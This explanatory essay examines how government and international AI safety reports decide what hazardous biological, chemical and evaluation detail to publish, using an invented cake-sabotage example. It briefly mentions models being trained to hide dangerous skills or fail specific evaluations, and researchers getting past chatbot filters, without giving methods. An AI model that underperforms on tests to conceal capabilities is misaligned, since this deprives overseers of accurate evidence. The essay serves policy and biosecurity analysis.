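# How government and international AI safety reports handle hazardous detail

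## The reports and the kinds of detail at stake

Governments and international bodies publish reports on what advanced AI systems can do and what harm could follow. These reports cover deliberate misuse, including whether an AI system could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. A precise description of the help a system gives could give readers some of the same help. But if the writers leave out the details, policymakers and outside scientists cannot check the claim.

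The most relevant publications are the International AI Safety Report and test results from national AI safety and security institutes. In the report, an international group of experts reviews existing research. The institutes are government bodies that test AI systems themselves and publish some of the results.

### The International AI Safety Report

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Countries at the summit agreed to a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and the UK commissioned the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the group would summarise the best existing research, add no new material and make no policy recommendations.

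An interim version came out in May 2024 as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN took part. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) says the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change inspired the project. The first full edition followed in January 2025, two shorter Key Updates appeared later that year, and the second edition came out in February 2026.

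The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on research published before December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The panel and outside reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, comment on drafts, but the writing team has full discretion over the content. The team narrowed the scope from the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy and copyright, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2026 edition has one section on cyberattacks and another on biological and chemical risks.

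The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, easily confused with this one because Bengio co-chairs it. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers a much wider range of topics, including education, agriculture and culture, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

The International AI Safety Report synthesizes what others have chosen to publish. Much of its material on biology and chemistry comes from the companies that built the AI systems. For instance, its chart comparing AI performance with that of human experts is based on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If a company left a detail out of its document, the Report's writers cannot include it. A detail may therefore be missing from the Report because someone else decided to omit it, and readers often cannot tell who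 made that decision.

### The national institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 and turned into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute took its current name on 14 February 2025. It is not a regulator, and it does not certify any system as safe or decide whether a company may release a model.

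AISI published its first technical post on its own tests in May 2024. The post gave headline results for publicly available models in four areas: cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomous systems, and safeguards, meaning measures such as refusal training or output filters that should stop an AI system from giving harmful help. A first public overview, the Frontier AI Trends Report, followed in December 2025 and drew on two years of testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI also supplies some of the evidence in the International AI Safety Report and runs its secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

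Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. The two governments agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would work together on testing, standards and research. CAISI's role may have grown since then. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* relays a mid-2026 Financial Times story that CAISI and the National Security Agency were expected to help set and monitor the White House's standards for approving new models.

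An institute that runs its own tests has the questions, answers and scores, and decides how much of them to publish. The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research, so the choice there is mostly about how much detail to repeat.

### When true information is hazardous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard". In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition does not settle whether such information should be published. Bostrom catalogued the ways in which knowledge can cause harm, but expressly left open how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness.

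Three of his types bear directly on AI safety reports. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared person needs; sometimes learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a particularly potent option, even if every fact about it is already public.

Attention hazards weaken a common defence of disclosure, that the information is already on the internet. Bostrom argues that an adversary must search among countless ways of doing harm. A government document that picks out the most worrying ones shortens the search. Secrecy can also shorten it, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. A conspicuous blank in an official report could have this effect.

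Bengio and colleagues use "information hazards" slightly differently, to mean the harmful information rather than the risk. Separate terms are clearer, so here "information hazard" means the risk, and "hazardous detail" means information in a report that could help a reader cause harm, such as a named agent or a working exploit (an attack method that uses a software flaw).

### Evaluations, expert baselines and uplift

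An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, often a set of questions that yields a score. A score is hard to interpret on its own, so testers may put the same questions to human specialists, whose result is the expert baseline. Uplift is the extra success people have at a task when they can use an AI system, compared with a baseline such as internet access alone.

A harmless invented case shows the difference. Suppose a government worries that AI systems could help people sabotage village baking contests. Its testers give an AI system 60 questions about failed cakes, and it answers 45 correctly, or 75%. Professional bakers average 36, or 60%, so the system scores 125% of the expert baseline. The testers then recruit 200 amateurs and ask each to make a sponge cake collapse. Of the 100 with internet access alone, 20 succeed, compared with 30 of the 100 who also have the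 AI system, an uplift of ten percentage points.

A system can outscore every baker in the country and still give amateurs no uplift, because they ask it the wrong questions or lack the manual skill to follow its advice. A small uplift in one trial doesn't prove the system harmless either, since other people might use it better.

Reports also compare models with experts in different ways. On the Report's chart, 100% means the best available system matched the experts' score. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues cite a model that outperformed 94% of specialists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. That figure ranks the model among individual specialists, so it cannot go on the same scale. Some documents omit the comparison or leave it vague. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point to claims that a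 model scored "above human average" with no clear account of how expert the humans were.

### A ladder of specificity

The table lists the levels of detail between "AI could help with weapons" and a set of instructions, from most general to most specific. It uses the baking contest as the example at each level.

| Rung | What a report discloses | The invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk category | The kind of harm | AI systems could help people sabotage baking contests. |
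| 2. Type of task | The skill that the test covers | The test covers explaining why cakes fail. |
| 3. Score | The result, ideally beside an expert baseline | The system answered 75% of the questions correctly; professional bakers answered 60%. |
| 4. Test design | How testers built, ran and marked the test | Pastry chefs wrote and marked 60 short-answer questions. The system had one attempt at each, with its safeguards off. |
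| 5. Test question | An actual item from the test | A sponge rises well, then sinks in the middle before it is done. What is the likeliest cause? |
| 6. Named agent or target | The particular substance, organism or computer system | Baking powder, in a Victoria sponge. |
| 7. Working procedure | The steps, with quantities | Before the contestant arrives, stir three extra teaspoons of baking powder into her flour. |

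The first three rungs are very useful to policymakers. A saboteur who reads them learns only that an AI system may be worth asking, which in Bostrom's terms is at most an idea or attention hazard. The seventh rung is clearly a data hazard, and evaluators never need to publish it to support their findings.

Scientists mostly want to know how a test was run, including how many questions there were, who marked the answers and what resources the human participants had. These details seem to offer a saboteur very little. The risk of publishing the questions themselves is harder to judge. Even without its answer, a question can reveal which step defeats most people, and a good test of dangerous skills is likely to concentrate on such steps.

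McCaslin and colleagues propose a checklist that goes up to the fifth rung. They ask developers to report the threat that a test addresses, the number and type of questions, the scoring method, the performance of the human comparison group, and one example question with the AI system's response. If any of this is too sensitive to publish, they recommend that the developer leave it out, show it to an independent third party such as an institute, and include a statement from that party in the published report.

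The ladder is a simplification, because danger doesn't rise evenly from rung to rung. A name found in every textbook adds little danger, while a score broken down by sub-task could reveal the stage where AI help is most valuable. Separate publications can also be more dangerous together than alone, for example if one gives the design of a test and another a sample question.

### Five reasons for leaving something out

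Bengio and colleagues note that chemical and biological evaluation results are reported in varying detail, and that some are unpublished "due to sensitivity concerns". "Sensitivity" can refer to at least five reasons for withholding information. Several may apply to the same withheld test question, but they protect different things and would stop applying under different conditions.

The most obvious reason to withhold detail is that it could help a reader do harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, has tried to turn this concern into a practical scheme for biology. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts information from safety evaluations into what the public may see, what should stay within networks of trusted experts, and what should remain private. The scheme is precautionary, so information moves to a wider circle only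 when confidence is high. The passage of time alone does not remove the risk of misuse, because a dangerous procedure stays dangerous for as long as it works.

Test protection means keeping questions secret so that scores stay accurate, even when the questions are harmless. Public questions can end up in the data on which developers train the next model, and that model's score then overstates its ability. This problem, called data contamination, would spoil a test on baking as much as a test on pathogens. Once the testers retire a test, they no longer have this reason to keep its questions secret.

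Commercial confidentiality protects the company whose system is being tested. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted that competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what AI firms tell one another, and offered the new institute as a trusted intermediary. In the same paper, it acknowledged that the institute's evaluations would depend on access to the companies' systems. An institute that depends on this access has a motive to respect a company's wishes about what it publishes, and the company can lift the restriction at any time. Bostrom's typology also counts a rival's acquisition of a firm's intellectual property as an information hazard, so readers can't tell from the phrase "information hazard" alone whether an omission protects the public or a business.

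Governments classify details that draw on state secrets. The department believes only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require "very sensitive knowledge". Bengio and colleagues add that relevant data is often classified, particularly data on how states use AI. A government may classify a fact because releasing it would help an attacker, or because it would reveal what the government knows or how it found out. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies, and only the government can release the material.

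Legal risk can limit what researchers study as well as what they publish. Researchers who study how far AI assists weapons development, or who publish what they find, risk unintentionally breaching national security laws, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Bengio and colleagues, the risk is greatest for real-world uplift studies, in which people carry out the task with and without AI. Researchers therefore often use proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures similar to the dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria. When a report gives uplift only for a proxy task, it is quite possible that nobody has measured uplift on the dangerous task, so the report may not be withholding a figure.

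## How findings are filtered before publication

Several decisions determine whether the public can read a finding about a dangerous capability, and each one removes detail. Some of the largest losses occur before anyone drafts a report, because legal and practical limits on research prevent some findings from being made.

### Whether anyone runs the study

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, warns of legal risk in Box 2.3, which explains why biological and chemical risks are hard to assess. The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions ban the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. They bind states, which apply them to individuals through national criminal law. Both allow protective work, such as developing vaccines or testing gas masks. Whether a study is legal can therefore depend on its purpose and on exactly what the participants make,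 and researchers with good intentions may not know in advance what is allowed.

A team might even complete an experiment lawfully and then be unable to publish the results. The box gives no example of an abandoned study and no estimate of how many there have been. Outsiders would struggle to estimate the number, since a study that never started leaves no results to cite. But Bengio and colleagues do mention that legal barriers and treaty obligations make it harder to test whether toxin designs proposed by AI tools would work.

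These limits affect real-world uplift studies most, so researchers often use benign proxy tasks. They identify the skills the dangerous task requires and look for a harmless task that requires similar ones, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical. They then measure uplift on the harmless task and infer that the system would give similar help with the dangerous one, although the experiment provides no direct evidence for this inference.

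The baking contest shows how a proxy test can miss part of a threat. Suppose the village forbids anyone to ruin a cake, even for research. The testers could ask amateurs to rescue a sinking sponge cake instead, which takes much the same knowledge as ruining one. If the AI system helps people rescue more cakes, it would probably help a saboteur too. But a saboteur must also reach the cake unnoticed, which the proxy doesn't test.

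In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI staff wrote that directly exploring a capability to cause large-scale harm would be dangerous, and that evaluators who use proxies need clear evidence that these are appropriate. That evidence is awkward to publish because, to show that a harmless task resembles a dangerous one, an evaluator has to describe what the dangerous one requires. AISI also noted that detailed modelling of how a capability could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about the route and the people who might take it. Readers may therefore see the result on the proxy without the argument that connects it to a weapon.

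AISI considers one advantage of state testing to be that government experts can build national security information into their evaluations. Classified information may therefore influence which tests evaluators choose or how they interpret a score without appearing in the published result.

Time and money also limit what evaluators study. Bengio and colleagues describe comprehensive studies of weapons development as rare and expensive, and note that chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones. In 2024 AISI was piloting a staged approach that began with automated tests lasting a few days. Worrying results led to more manual work, and only the most serious cases received several weeks of work, which could include an uplift study. A report may therefore lack an uplift figure because the quick tests found nothing worrying, or because the company's release date left too little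 time for a study.

### Who sees the full result

For its first two years, AISI shared its results primarily within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Government and companies do not necessarily receive the same information.

AISI limits access even among its own staff. It divides them into groups with named members, and each group sees only what its role requires. Staff use code names for the main AI companies and for each test of an unreleased model. These measures protect commercial secrets and information about how people could misuse a system.

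AISI wants to tell a company what it needs to know about a result to trust it and repair its safeguards, but without revealing the full testing methodology. A company that knew the test questions could train its model on them. For the same reason, AISI asks for non-logging guarantees, which are promises that the company will not record the tests run on its computers. In October 2024, AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might be relevant to national security. A company may therefore learn less about its own model than the government does.

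AISI does not specify what "government channels" means. The phrase could cover a one-page summary for a minister or complete transcripts for a security agency. When AISI decided to publish more widely, it cited the pace of AI progress and the public's need for accessible data, but did not claim that the results had become less sensitive. It published a selection of aggregated results without naming models or companies, so readers cannot trace a score to a particular system or see whether one weak model pulled an average down.

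### AISI's rule for publication

AISI published an early version of its rule in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024). The institute said it keeps details of its methodology confidential because revealing them would risk "manipulation". It promised to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

That November, AISI's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, gave a shorter explanation in *Our First Year*. They wrote that AISI could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. The reason changed again in December 2025, when the institute withheld information about its methods for high-risk tasks from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* "to prevent misuse".

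| Date | What AISI withholds | Reason it gives |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (AISI) | Details of its methodology | Risk of manipulation |
| February 2024 (AISI) | Part of its results | Proprietary, sensitive or national security information |
| November 2024 (Ilott and Leung) | Part of its results | Sensitive material |
| December 2025 (AISI) | Details of high-risk tasks and the methods behind them | Prevention of misuse |

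AISI did not define "manipulation" in the February statement, but the best clue is its October 2024 post, which mentions concerns that AI systems "might be manipulated to fail specific evaluation tasks". If AISI meant the same thing in February, the 2024 rule protects the accuracy of the tests, because a developer who knew how AISI tests for a dangerous skill could train a model to hide it, making the score useless as a measure of that skill. The 2025 rule instead protects the public from people who would use the details to cause harm.

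Fear of misuse and fear of manipulation can lead to opposite decisions about whether to keep a question secret. A retired question about a dangerous procedure would be kept secret only for fear of misuse, and a harmless question in current use only for fear of manipulation.

For dangerous material, however, the wording seems to have changed more than the policy. The February 2024 statement already restricted sensitive and national security information, which would cover most details that could help someone build a weapon. The institute changed its name a year later, in February 2025, which may explain why it now talks more openly about misuse. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the focus on risks with security implications.

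The written rule on methods narrowed from methodology in general to the methodology of high-risk tasks, but AISI had already been publishing some of its methods. In its May 2024 post on its first tests, AISI (2024) said it measured whether models complied with harmful requests, answered correctly and completed tasks. It also described how an AI model graded the replies and how staff checked some of those grades against human ones. In the same period it made its testing software, Inspect, freely available, and by November it was releasing dozens of evaluations to run on it, as Ilott and Leung report. The 2025 wording is closer than the earlier wording to what AISI had been doing since the spring of 2024.

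It is unclear whether AISI has given up the older reason or just stopped mentioning it. The second seems more likely, since the chemistry and biology question sets behind the Trends Report are still private. AISI says they cover laboratory techniques and general knowledge, but does not say whether it considers them high-risk. Because AISI does not define that term, readers cannot tell which omissions the rule explains.

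### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

AISI's statements are too short to help an evaluator decide what to do with a particular chart or test question. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 brief on reporting tiers is more detailed, and Bengio and colleagues cite it on information hazards in Box 2.3. The brief reflects preliminary thinking among the Forum's member companies, and its recommendations are general rather than absolute.

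| Tier | Audience | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public disclosure | Everyone | The research question, field of biology, outline of the method, participants' expertise, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings and limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results, and an outline of how testers enhanced the model |
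| 3. Private disclosure | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, specifics of its training data, and private datasets |

A threat model is an account of who might cause a harm and how. The Forum would tell the public which question a study addresses, but would show the full threat model only to trusted contacts. If the potential harm is very large, it would keep the threat model mostly private. It also recommends that a public report on a benchmark include one example question, with hazardous parts such as the name of a virus removed.

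The Frontier Model Forum recommends that detailed methods for uplift studies stay within trusted networks or remain private, but that public reports include the participants' performance. A reader could learn how much better people did with AI, but only roughly what the task was. This is a serious loss for outside scientists, who need the details of the task to judge how well it stands in for a dangerous one.

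The tier can also depend on the result. Model names, example tasks, analysis methods and main findings are normally public, but an evaluator may withhold them if they reveal something dangerous. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level. Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because such a study contains less that needs to be withheld and outsiders have good reason to check a reassuring claim.

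Publishing less detail when findings are more worrying is sensible for each study taken separately, but it skews the public record, because readers get the most evidence about the least worrying models. A change in the level of detail can also help an adversary. If a developer has published full results for several models and then reports only "high risk" for the next one, the adversary knows which model to focus on.

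The Frontier Model Forum's brief gives conflicting advice about public models with exploitable weaknesses. It recommends naming a tested model if it is publicly available, because outside security experts can then help to reduce the risk. But it also advises against publishing the fact that a particular model has an exploitable weakness if this could greatly increase biological risk. The safer course is to warn the developer first, which fits the Forum's advice to withhold such findings until someone has fixed the problem.

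The Forum would allow wider sharing of a weakness once it has been fixed, or after a set period such as 12 months. This works for a model that runs on a company's own computers, but it works badly for an open-weight model because, as AISI points out, the developer cannot patch copies that other people hold. A method shared after 12 months would still work on those copies.

The experts also disagreed about model enhancements, the techniques that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Many wanted these in the public tier, but the Frontier Model Forum found too little consensus and put them in the second tier. As a compromise, it suggests that evaluators could publish the number of hours they spent. This would help readers interpret a low score, which can mean either that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard.

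### What the International Report can choose

The International Report draws on published research, so its writers mainly choose what to collect and how closely to repeat it. They can easily include a developer that publishes detailed biology results in a comparison, but they have to leave out one that publishes nothing.

Leaving a detail out of the Report gives limited protection, because a patient reader can usually trace it through the reference list. The text stays fairly general, but the section on biological and chemical risks alone draws on more than 70 works. Gathering these references in one place may itself create an attention hazard, even if every work is harmless.

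When the International Report omits a published fact, scientists and saboteurs can still look it up. An institute with unpublished data has much more control over access to information, so its mistakes are more serious. If AISI prints a dangerous test question, it releases new information that it cannot take back, but if it withholds too much, scientists may have nowhere else to find the evidence.

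### Written procedures and freedom of information

Bengio and colleagues describe their review process in some depth but mention no specific check for hazardous detail. Subject-matter experts read early drafts before the advisory panel and other reviewers comment on a consolidated version. The reviewers included RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which have both published research on AI and biological weapons, so people with relevant knowledge had a chance to object. The team may also have an internal procedure that it does not describe. It would help outsiders to know who checks drafts for hazardous detail and by what standard.

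AISI's public descriptions of its process similarly include no separate step for deciding whether a finding is safe to publish. Before testing begins, AISI reviews and approves each experiment's design, along with a draft report that sets out the expected form of the results. Research directors and outside advisers give feedback at this stage. AISI presents the process as quality assurance. The Frontier Model Forum is more explicit, stating in its *AI-Bio Workstream* that it releases its own material on AI and biology only after careful review by domain experts.

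In the UK, people can also request unpublished information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which answers requests about AISI's work. In *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024), for example, DSIT disclosed part of the information someone had requested about an AISI event in San Francisco.

Test questions or full results would be harder to obtain through a request. Section 24(1) of the Act exempts information from disclosure when national security requires it, but the authority must still weigh the public interest. Section 23(1) exempts information that comes from or relates to certain security bodies, including the intelligence agency GCHQ, without weighing the public interest. Sections 38 (health and safety) and 43 (commercial interests) might also apply.

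DSIT has already relied on the national security exemption in a case about the 2024 general election. It released more material during the Information Commissioner's investigation, and the Commissioner did not uphold the complaint about the exemption, according to the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). A complaint can therefore lead to the release of some information even if it is not upheld.

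Requesters may learn very little about why they lost. In *Dr Andrew Lownie v The Information Commissioner*, the tribunal members Neville, Cosgrave and Chafer (2026) ruled that information held by the Foreign Office was exempt under section 23(1) or 24(1), and gave separate closed reasons to the Commissioner and the government. In the dispute behind *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor*, the Home Office confirmed that it held a set of internal reports but refused to disclose even their titles. Neither case concerned AI evaluations, so they do not settle how the Commissioner would treat a request for AISI's test questions.

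## What the International AI Safety Report says about biological and chemical weapons

In Section 2.1.4 of the 2026 edition, which runs about seven pages, Bengio and colleagues describe how AI systems could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, how good the evidence is, and what AI companies have done in response. They report many results but very little about how anyone obtained them.

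### What the section contains

The section mainly concerns general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. These systems can give instructions for obtaining and making pathogens and toxins, simplify technical procedures, and help find out why an experiment failed. They can also supply some "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how usually picked up in a laboratory. Some can advise a user live over video or audio. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the information is already on the internet, but argue that AI lets novices find it faster and apply it to their own situation.

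These statements describe types of task, so a reader learns what kind of question an AI system can answer, but not the answer. The report describes the obstacles just as generally, citing some experts who argue that novices would still struggle to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures.

The report includes a diagram that divides the development of a biological weapon into stages. Labels show which tasks someone could use general-purpose AI for, and which they could use specialised biological tools for. The diagram comes from a 2023 study by Rose and Nelson, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published openly. The labels are the most sensitive part because they suggest where AI is worth trying. A ranking of the tasks by how much AI helps would be far more useful to an attacker, but the labels do not provide one.

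The section's chart of AI performance against expert baselines covers just three companies. Ho and Berg (2025) show why in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2025. They looked at eight AI companies and found that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they had run biological evaluations. Meta said it had tested its latest models but gave almost no details. The chart's best score is therefore only the best among results that companies chose to publish.

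Bengio and colleagues also report what companies decided after testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each released models with extra safeguards because they could neither confirm nor rule out that the models had reached a dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind added safeguards after one of its models triggered an early warning. These decisions show policymakers that the companies took the risk seriously but reveal little about its size, since a company might take the same precaution after an inconclusive test as after an alarming one. Naming the models could attract people who want to misuse them, but the named models have the stronger safeguards.

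| Rung | What section 2.1.4 contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk category | AI could help people develop biological and chemical weapons. |
| 2. Type of task | Instructions, troubleshooting and tacit knowledge; a diagram of the stages where AI applies |
| 3. Score | Results compared with experts; the share of biological tools open to misuse |
| 4. Test design | Very little beyond the comparison with internet access and some general criticism of earlier studies |
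| 5. Test question | None |
| 6. Named agent or target | One toxin |
| 7. Working procedure | None |

The International AI Safety Report omits working procedures and test questions, as one would expect. More surprisingly, it includes little about test design, which is less dangerous, yet names a toxin. Danger does not seem to have been the only criterion for deciding which details to include.

### From the Virology Capabilities Test to one sentence

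The International AI Safety Report devotes one sentence to a test on which a model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The model was OpenAI's o3, and the test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed and which Götting and colleagues described in a 2025 paper.

Ho and Berg explain that the test's questions concern practical problems in complex virology work, and that many include an image as well as text. The question writers wanted to test tacit knowledge, so they aimed for questions whose answers people could not find on the internet. Testers can present a question in several formats. SecureBio recommends one in which the respondent must select all the correct statements from a list and none of the incorrect ones. The human experts answered in this format, which is harder for AI models than ordinary multiple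 choice or open-ended questions.

The experts were virologists who answered questions in their own specialties and could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. The o3 model scored 43.8%, the highest of any model as of June 2025. Ho and Berg report all this without quoting a question, which shows that a writer can explain the design of a sensitive test in some depth without revealing its contents.

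The Report's sentence includes the model's name, the type of task and the model's rank among the experts. It omits both scores, the test's format and the conditions under which the experts worked. Omitting the conditions makes the result look weaker than it was, because a reader might imagine virologists answering from memory on unfamiliar topics, when they had the internet and questions in their own fields. Omitting the scores makes it look stronger, because few readers would guess that o3 could outrank most of the experts and still get most of the questions wrong.

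AI developers can also confuse beating experts with mastering a test. Ho and Berg found that, because its model had passed the expert baseline, Anthropic had called the virology test "saturated", meaning models had little room left to improve. They thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score was only 43.8%.

The missing scores and conditions would not help anyone make a weapon. They were probably left out to save space in a document for policymakers, and a short clause giving both scores would have prevented most of the confusion.

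But the scores would not show whether AI helps people in a laboratory. Ho and Berg distinguish tacit knowledge in general from "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill people acquire by doing experiments. Multiple-choice questions generally do not test this skill. Sceptics consider it a major barrier to weapons development, though Ho and Berg suspect the sceptics overstate its importance. Bengio and colleagues allow for the distinction by writing that AI can provide "some kinds of" tacit knowledge, but a reader new to the subject is unlikely to notice.

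The Report leaves out even more detail when it presents a claim about uplift. Bengio and colleagues cite a recent "real-world uplift study" in which AI systems without safeguards gave people "substantial assistance" with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with a group that had only the internet. The source is Anthropic's document on its Claude Opus 4 model, and Ho and Berg describe the trial as text-based. The trial fits the Report's definition of a real-world study, but many readers will picture people working in a laboratory.

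Bengio and colleagues use the word "substantial" instead of giving a number. Anthropic had published some figures, including a score of 25% for people with internet access alone and a threshold of five times that score for "significant additional risk". Ho and Berg point out that five times 25% is 125%, which makes sense only if participants could score more than 100%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores or the marking scheme. There may be a good safety reason to withhold the marking scheme, since it could show which parts of a weapons plan matter most, but it is hard to think of one for withholding the range. Bengio and colleagues could at least have said that the trial was text-based.

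### The figures on biological AI tools

Besides chatbots, the section covers specialised AI tools that researchers train on biological or chemical data, for example to design proteins. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of these were fully open source. They add that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

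The figures on misuse come from the Global Risk Index, which Webster and colleagues published in 2025. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience produced the index together, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. They assessed 57 tools and rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case assessment.

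The 23% in the Report is therefore 13 tools out of 57, and the 61.5% must be 8 out of 13. If the assessors had rated one of those eight tools differently, the second figure would have changed by several percentage points. A percentage with a decimal place suggests much more precision than 13 tools can support. Printing the counts would have carried no risk.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, includes some context that the Report leaves out. The index identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of these 57, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. The analysis found no correlation between how useful a tool's capabilities were for misuse and how accessible the tool was. The index therefore does not support the conclusion that dangerous tools are unusually easy to obtain, which a reader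 might draw from the 61.5% figure alone.

The way the index rates tools may also affect the 61.5% figure. Bengio and colleagues say the tools had high misuse potential because of their "dangerous capabilities and accessibility". If being easy to obtain helps a tool earn a Red rating, we should expect many Red tools to be open source.

The Report's figure on safeguards closely matches a count by Epoch AI. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had safeguards such as filtered training data or restricted access. It also reported that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. The Report omits this finding, which matters for the overall risk.

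Two months after the Report, Epoch AI published a larger count, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. It covers 1,196 models, of which 3.2% had documented safeguards. The share was 95% among the leading general-purpose language models and 1.4% among the other biological models. Epoch AI used an AI system to extract most of this information from research papers, and people then checked every model for which the system had found a safeguard. These checks would catch safeguards that the system had invented but not ones it had missed, so the true share could be somewhat higher. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards worked.

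The same database also casts doubt on the Report's statement that most biological AI tools are open-weight. Epoch AI found that developers had released the weights of about 23% of models, although 58% came with the code needed to run them. The two sources may cover different tools, since Epoch AI's larger database is limited to models released from about September 2024 onwards. They may also differ in what they count as open. Policymakers considering restrictions need to know which meaning applies, because developers keep more control when they publish only code than when they publish the weights.

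### A toxin, two tools and ways past filters

The Report says that AI tools can generate modified designs for toxins, and it names a well-known toxin as an example. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the name alone, which is familiar from textbooks and news stories. The full sentence reveals slightly more because it connects the toxin with a type of tool and a way of using it, which makes it a small attention hazard in Bostrom's terms.

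Naming a familiar toxin makes a minister more likely to grasp the point. The research also has a defensive use, since Bengio and colleagues cite the same paper again when they discuss screening orders for synthetic DNA. Still, they could have written "known toxins" instead, because the name makes the sentence more vivid but adds nothing to the evidence.

Tool names are a harder case, because a person can use a tool. The section names two specialised biological tools. Google DeepMind's protein designer AlphaProteo is available only to selected researchers, so naming it gives nobody access. The second is open-weight, so anyone can download it. The Report names this second tool in one place and describes what such tools do in another, and a shared reference number connects the two passages.

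The Global Risk Index appears to have been published with more caution. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, note that the index does not name the tools it assessed, and interpret this as a deliberate attempt to limit information hazards. A public list of capable tools with no safeguards would save an attacker a lot of searching. For the observatory that will succeed the index, RAND plans to publish summaries and share detailed assessments only with trusted government users. Epoch AI publishes its database without the information on safeguards, which researchers can request.

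Such a rule is hard to follow consistently, because anyone who wants to point out a specific gap in the evidence will be tempted to break it. Manlangit and colleagues say they will discuss tools only by category, because names could serve as "a roadmap for misuse", but later in the same paper they name a family of protein-design models. They had a legitimate reason to do so, since they wanted to show that a general database had missed some members of the family.

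The International AI Safety Report also mentions three ways in which researchers got past the filters on general-purpose systems. It describes each in a few words, without giving an example of a successful request or naming the models it worked on. The categories show policymakers that these methods do not require programming skills, which is important for them to know. They might also give a would-be attacker ideas, although anyone who experimented with a chatbot would probably think of the same methods fairly soon.

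A general description of a weakness in a filter is easier to justify than a description of a weapon, partly because companies can improve their filters, while a toxin has no comparable fix.

### Whether citing public papers adds risk

One view is that citing a public paper adds no meaningful risk. Anyone can find the paper with a search engine, and a specialist who could use its methods has probably heard of it already. Citations also matter more in this section than in most, because the text includes so little about how researchers ran their tests. Readers have to follow the citation to learn how well the virologists scored, and without it they would have only the writing team's word for the claim about the 94%.

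The Report's own account of AI risk supports the opposing view, that a collection of references can itself be an attention hazard. The Report says that AI systems can lower barriers by "combining and interpreting" complex information already on the internet. If it is dangerous for an AI system to collect and organise public information, it could also be dangerous for experts to do so.

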